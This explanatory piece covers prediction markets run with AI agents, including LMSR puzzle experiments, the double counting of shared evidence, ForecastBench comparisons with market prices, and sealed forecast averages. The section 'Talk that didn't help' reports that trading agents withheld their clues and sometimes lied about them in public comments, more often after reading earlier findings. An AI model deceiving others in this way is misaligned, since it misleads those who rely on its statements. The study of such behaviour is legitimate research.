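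The result can fail when its assumptions are relaxed. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) showed that markets with separable contracts can fail to combine traders' information when some traders are averse to bets with unclear odds. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable. A market's sponsor rarely knows exactly who has which information, so it would be hard to check in advance whether a contract is separable.

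### Three agents and four puzzles

Galanis tested the theorem with AI agents. Each market asked whether a company's profits would pass a target. The answer depended on three clues, such as whether sales in one country had passed a million. Each clue was equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Three agents with £1,000 each took turns trading in an LMSR market with b = 100, for three, six or nine rounds in total. The agents knew how the clues determined the answer and who had seen which clue.

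The contracts in all four puzzles were separable, so the price should have reached the contract's true value every time. The table shows the prices that ideal agents would set if each moved the price to its own probability and knew that the others did the same.

| Puzzle | The answer is yes if | Clues each agent sees | Actual clues | Ideal prices after each agent trades | Median probability on the right answer |
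|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are favourable | One | All favourable | 0.75, 1, 1 | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | All three are favourable | One | Third unfavourable | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | All three are favourable | One | All favourable | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are favourable | The other two agents' | All favourable | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

In the very hard puzzle, agents have to learn from a price that doesn't move:

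1. The first agent sees that clues 2 and 3 are favourable. The answer depends on clue 1, so it sets the price at 0.50. It would have set zero if both clues had been unfavourable, so everyone learns that at least one of them is favourable.
2. The second agent sees that clues 1 and 3 are favourable and leaves the price at 0.50. If clue 3 had been unfavourable, this agent would have known that clue 2 was favourable. It would then have known the answer and moved the price to zero or one. Leaving the price alone therefore reveals that clue 3 is favourable.
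3. The third agent can see that clues 1 and 2 are favourable and now knows that clue 3 is too. Three favourable clues make the answer no, so it moves the price to zero.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat or face but their own. The models could describe that puzzle when asked, but Galanis found no sign in their comments that any recognised it here.

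The first wave had 1,772 markets and twelve teams. Eight teams each used copies of a single model, and four mixed different models. The models ranged from small open-weight ones to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across all the puzzles, the median market gave the right answer a probability of 0.91. People have similar limits, and in related experiments they rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

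Some markets did much worse than the median and ended with prices that made the wrong answer look almost certain. The average squared error was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a price fixed at 0.50 would have scored. The agents lost an average of £46 each, while ideal agents would have made £25 each from the sponsor's subsidy. More capable teams did better mainly because they avoided the worst mistakes, and their typical market was no more accurate than that of less capable teams.

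### Talk that didn't help

Letting the agents post public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, and neither did adding rounds or telling the agents to plan ahead. The experiment could have detected a fairly small average effect of comments, but not a small effect of the instruction to plan ahead.

These results match the theorem's predictions, but probably for a different reason. In theory, talk is unnecessary because prices already reveal everything. In the harder puzzles, prices didn't reveal everything, and three honest comments would have given every agent all the clues.

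The agents often withheld their clues from each other. Their private notes averaged 83.5 words and their public comments 40, but this is weak evidence of secrecy because reasoning takes more words than a comment. Galanis also had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's clue, withheld it or stated the opposite. Withholding and lying were more common in the three harder puzzles than in the easy one.

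Agents were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds in the experiment. They were more open in round 6 even when they knew that the market had nine rounds. An agent that planned ahead would instead become more open at its own last trade, when honesty can no longer hurt it, but the first and second agents in the trading order did not.

In another 1,728 markets, the agents read a summary of the first wave's findings before trading. Their forecasts were no more accurate, but they withheld more information and lied more. One finding in the summary was that public comments made no difference to accuracy, which may have discouraged the agents from sharing.

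### Better models, the same hard puzzle

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.10 of the truth.

| Puzzle | Four most capable teams in the first wave | April models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

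The April models' average squared error was 0.149, a clear improvement on 0.266. In the very hard puzzle, though, they were right no more often than earlier models, only less confident when they failed. About 10 percent of their markets ended with a price close to certainty on the wrong answer, compared with 30 percent for all first-wave teams, and the share ending near 0.50 rose from 38 to 66 percent. A price of 0.50 is less harmful than a confident mistake, but a reader can't tell from it whether nobody knows the answer or the traders have failed to combine what they know. Models released since April may do better.

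A company that owned all three agents wouldn't need a market for these puzzles, because it could give all three clues to one agent. That approach also worked well in Anthropic's test of group decisions. A market is more useful when the evidence belongs to people who won't share it, or when there is too much of it for one agent to read.

### Counting the same evidence ten times

Most AI forecasters work from public information, so a common problem is that they know the same things. Suppose ten agents each start from even odds, read the news and report a probability of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, a probability of 0.9998. If their evidence overlapped so much that the ten were worth only 1.4 independent forecasters, the combined odds would be (7/3)^1.4, or about 3.3 to 1, a probability of about 0.77.

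The effective number of forecasters is exactly the right exponent if each agent's evidence is the truth plus normally distributed noise, and the noise is equally correlated between every pair of agents. Begin and colleagues measured their figure of 1.4 on right and wrong answers instead, so 0.77 is only a rough estimate for agents like theirs.

The next table shows the average logarithmic penalty (lower is better) for each way of combining the reports, assuming such events happen 77 percent of the time.

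| How the ten reports are combined | Forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| As ten independent pieces of evidence | 0.9998 | 1.98 |
| As 1.4 independent pieces | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Ignored | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Treating the reports as independent is far worse than ignoring them, but a plain average is almost as good as the ideal combination. Averaging is therefore a safe default when agents share most of their evidence, even if nobody has measured the correlation.

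Agents in an LMSR market can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose all ten agents have read the same article, which justifies a price of 0.70. The first moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70. The second assumes that the first knew something different, adds its own reading of the article and moves the price to 0.84. If the rest do the same, the tenth moves it to 0.9998. This is nearly the opposite of herding, because every agent acts on its own evidence. With b = 100, an outsider who realised what had happened could expect to make 193 by selling until the price was back at 0.70.

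If the agents ignored the price and traded on the article alone, they would stop at 0.70, which is correct here. But if each agent had different evidence, ignoring the price would leave some of their information out of it. To interpret a price well, an agent has to judge how much of the evidence behind it is new.

### Do forecasters who see the price add anything to it?

In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues showed that groups of language models could approach the accuracy of a human crowd (cited in *ForesightFlow*, 2026). According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions.

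ForecastBench, an ongoing test with 500 questions per round, is one of the main sources of evidence. Half the questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Manifold. For these, entrants see the platform's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi AI's system had ranked above superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) on these market questions. The system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final forecast.

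The superforecasters, who made their predictions in 2024, could see the price too, so a high score might show only that a forecaster used it well. *Beyond Brier* explains that when a busy market is already close to the right probability, a forecaster who repeats the price scores almost as well as one who reached the same number by reasoning independently.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts on market questions that have since settled. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. None was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. This comparison slightly disadvantages the entrants, because the price they saw was ten days older and less accurate (a squared error of 0.084, versus 0.077). Even so, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than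 they would have by copying the older price.

Cassi came closest to beating the market, with a squared error 0.022 lower than the newer price's. Taken alone, this result would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004). The Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to consider the result alone. A good system can therefore probably add information to a price, though most systems don't.

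ForecastBench also runs its own models with and without the price. Dominus compared them on a scale where perfect forecasts score 100 and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50.

| Forecast | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Models without the price | 51.5 |
| Models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |

These models' forecasts contained almost no useful information when the models weren't given the market price, and were slightly less accurate than the price when they were. The models don't have the tools and custom software that the best entrants use, so we can't infer much from this result about systems like Cassi's.

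Some of the top 30 entries appear to copy market prices. In one entry, 67 percent of forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. That doesn't prove copying, because half of the questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, where any competent forecaster would give a similar answer.

### Less accurate than the price, but still useful

A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still improve accuracy when combined with it. Suppose a model's average squared distance from the true probability is 50 percent larger than the price's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The most accurate weighted average gives the model a weight of 0.36 and has 23 percent less squared error than the price alone. If the correlation rises to 0.82, the best weight for the model is zero. Showing a model the price can therefore improve the model's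 own score but, by making its errors more like the price's, leave its forecast much less useful to someone who already has the price.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on a set of heavily traded markets, the price was more accurate than its system, but a blend that gave the system's forecasts about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. For example, that blend would turn a price of 0.60 and a forecast of 0.75 into 0.65. On ForecastBench's market questions, where the system was more accurate than the price, adding the price didn't help. A review, *AI forecasting in 2026*, urges caution about the system's reported parity with superforecasters, because the questions had already settled and web searches can reveal the answers. A live test covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

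Adding more forecasters doesn't always help either. Metaculus runs a tournament in which AI forecasting bots compete with ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be due to chance, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Anyone who copies this approach should choose bots by their record on earlier questions, because choosing the winners afterwards makes a team look better than it is.

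It is also unclear how much the bots relied on human forecasts. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stewart says he couldn't find out whether the tournament hides the crowd's forecast from the bots. He worries that an AI forecaster that needs a crowd forecast would be much less useful on new questions, which don't have one yet.

### A market or a sealed average?

The simplest alternative to a market is to ask each agent for a forecast in secret and average the answers. No published experiment seems to have compared the two methods directly with AI agents, but the puzzles in Galanis's experiment can be used to calculate how averaging would have performed if each agent had correctly worked out a probability from the clues it saw and submitted it without seeing a price.

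| Puzzle | Sealed average: probability on the right answer | Median first-wave market |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 | Nearly 1 |
| Medium | 0.83 | Nearly 1 |
| Hard | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The typical market did better in three puzzles and equally well in the fourth. Averaging can't combine clues as trading can. In the hard puzzle, each agent's favourable clue justifies a forecast of only 0.25, and averaging three such forecasts still gives 0.25, although the clues together prove that the answer is yes.

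However, the sealed average is never as inaccurate as the worst markets. Its average squared error over the four puzzles is 0.226, lower than the first-wave markets' 0.266 but higher than the April models' 0.149. So on average, trading increased the error with weaker agents and reduced it with stronger ones.

This calculation favours the sealed average by assuming that agents make no mistakes with their own clues. But it also disadvantages the sealed average by scoring the hard puzzle only when all three clues are favourable, which happens in one case in eight. Over all eight combinations of clues, the sealed average's squared error in that puzzle would be 0.08 instead of 0.56.

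Wolfers and Zitzewitz showed in 2006 that if traders have a particular attitude to risk, the market price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by their money (explained in Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*). If one agent has $100 and puts the probability at 0.60, while another has $300 and puts it at 0.80, the price is 0.75. If the agents learn nothing from the price, the market's main advantage over a simple average is that agents with better records have more money and so more influence.

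That advantage disappears when the agents are equally good copies of one model. Asking a single agent to reconsider doesn't replace a market either. When Begin and colleagues had one agent revise its answers over three rounds, its accuracy fell from 76 to 67 percent.

The choice between a market and a sealed average should therefore depend mainly on what the agents know. If they have read the same public news, a sealed average is simpler and loses little. If they hold different private evidence and can reason well about one another's trades, a market can reach answers that an average would not.

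### Using both

An organiser can get both independent and price-informed forecasts by asking each agent for a sealed forecast before showing it the price and letting it trade. Comparing an agent's sealed forecast with its trades shows how much it relies on the price. Once enough questions have settled, the organiser can also work out how much weight to give the sealed forecasts alongside the price, which it couldn't do reliably if the agents had already seen the price. This only works if the agents can't find the price by searching the web.

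Paying agents for improving on the price discourages copying, because an agent that repeats the price gets nothing. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, an agent that reports 0.80 when the price is 0.70 gains 13.4 if the event happens and loses 40.5 if it doesn't. On average, it gains 2.6 if the right probability is 0.80 and loses 2.8 if it is 0.70.

This rule works for sealed forecasts too. The score subtracted for the market price doesn't depend on what the agent reports, so an agent that hasn't seen the price still does best by reporting its true forecast. An outside forecaster would probably want a fixed fee as well, since it could lose money if it knew less than the market. The organiser should use a price from before the agents could trade. Otherwise, an agent might push the price the wrong way and then collect a reward for correcting it.

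Sealed payments can be wasteful when agents are copies of one another. If ten copies all report 0.80, the organiser pays for the same improvement ten times and expects to pay 26 in total. In an LMSR market, the first copy moves the price to 0.80 and the other nine earn nothing by agreeing, so the organiser expects to pay 2.6. Separate payments also allow the risk-free collusion that special scoring rules are meant to prevent.

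Using different models makes both methods more informative because it lowers the correlation between errors. In Galanis's experiment, teams whose members differed more in ability had smaller errors in the worst markets, but not in typical ones. The poor performance of the 274-bot team suggests that an organiser should add a weak model only if its forecasts improve the combined result.

Sealed forecasts are better suited to questions that take years to settle, because they don't tie up traders' money. Maresca simulated markets in which language models traded contracts whose true probability was known. Extending the horizon from four days to two years biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, but the share of wealth that agents put into the market fell from 75 to 17 percent. Paying interest on their positions, as Kalshi and Polymarket now do, raised that share to 62 percent and removed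 about 83 percent of the loss in accuracy.
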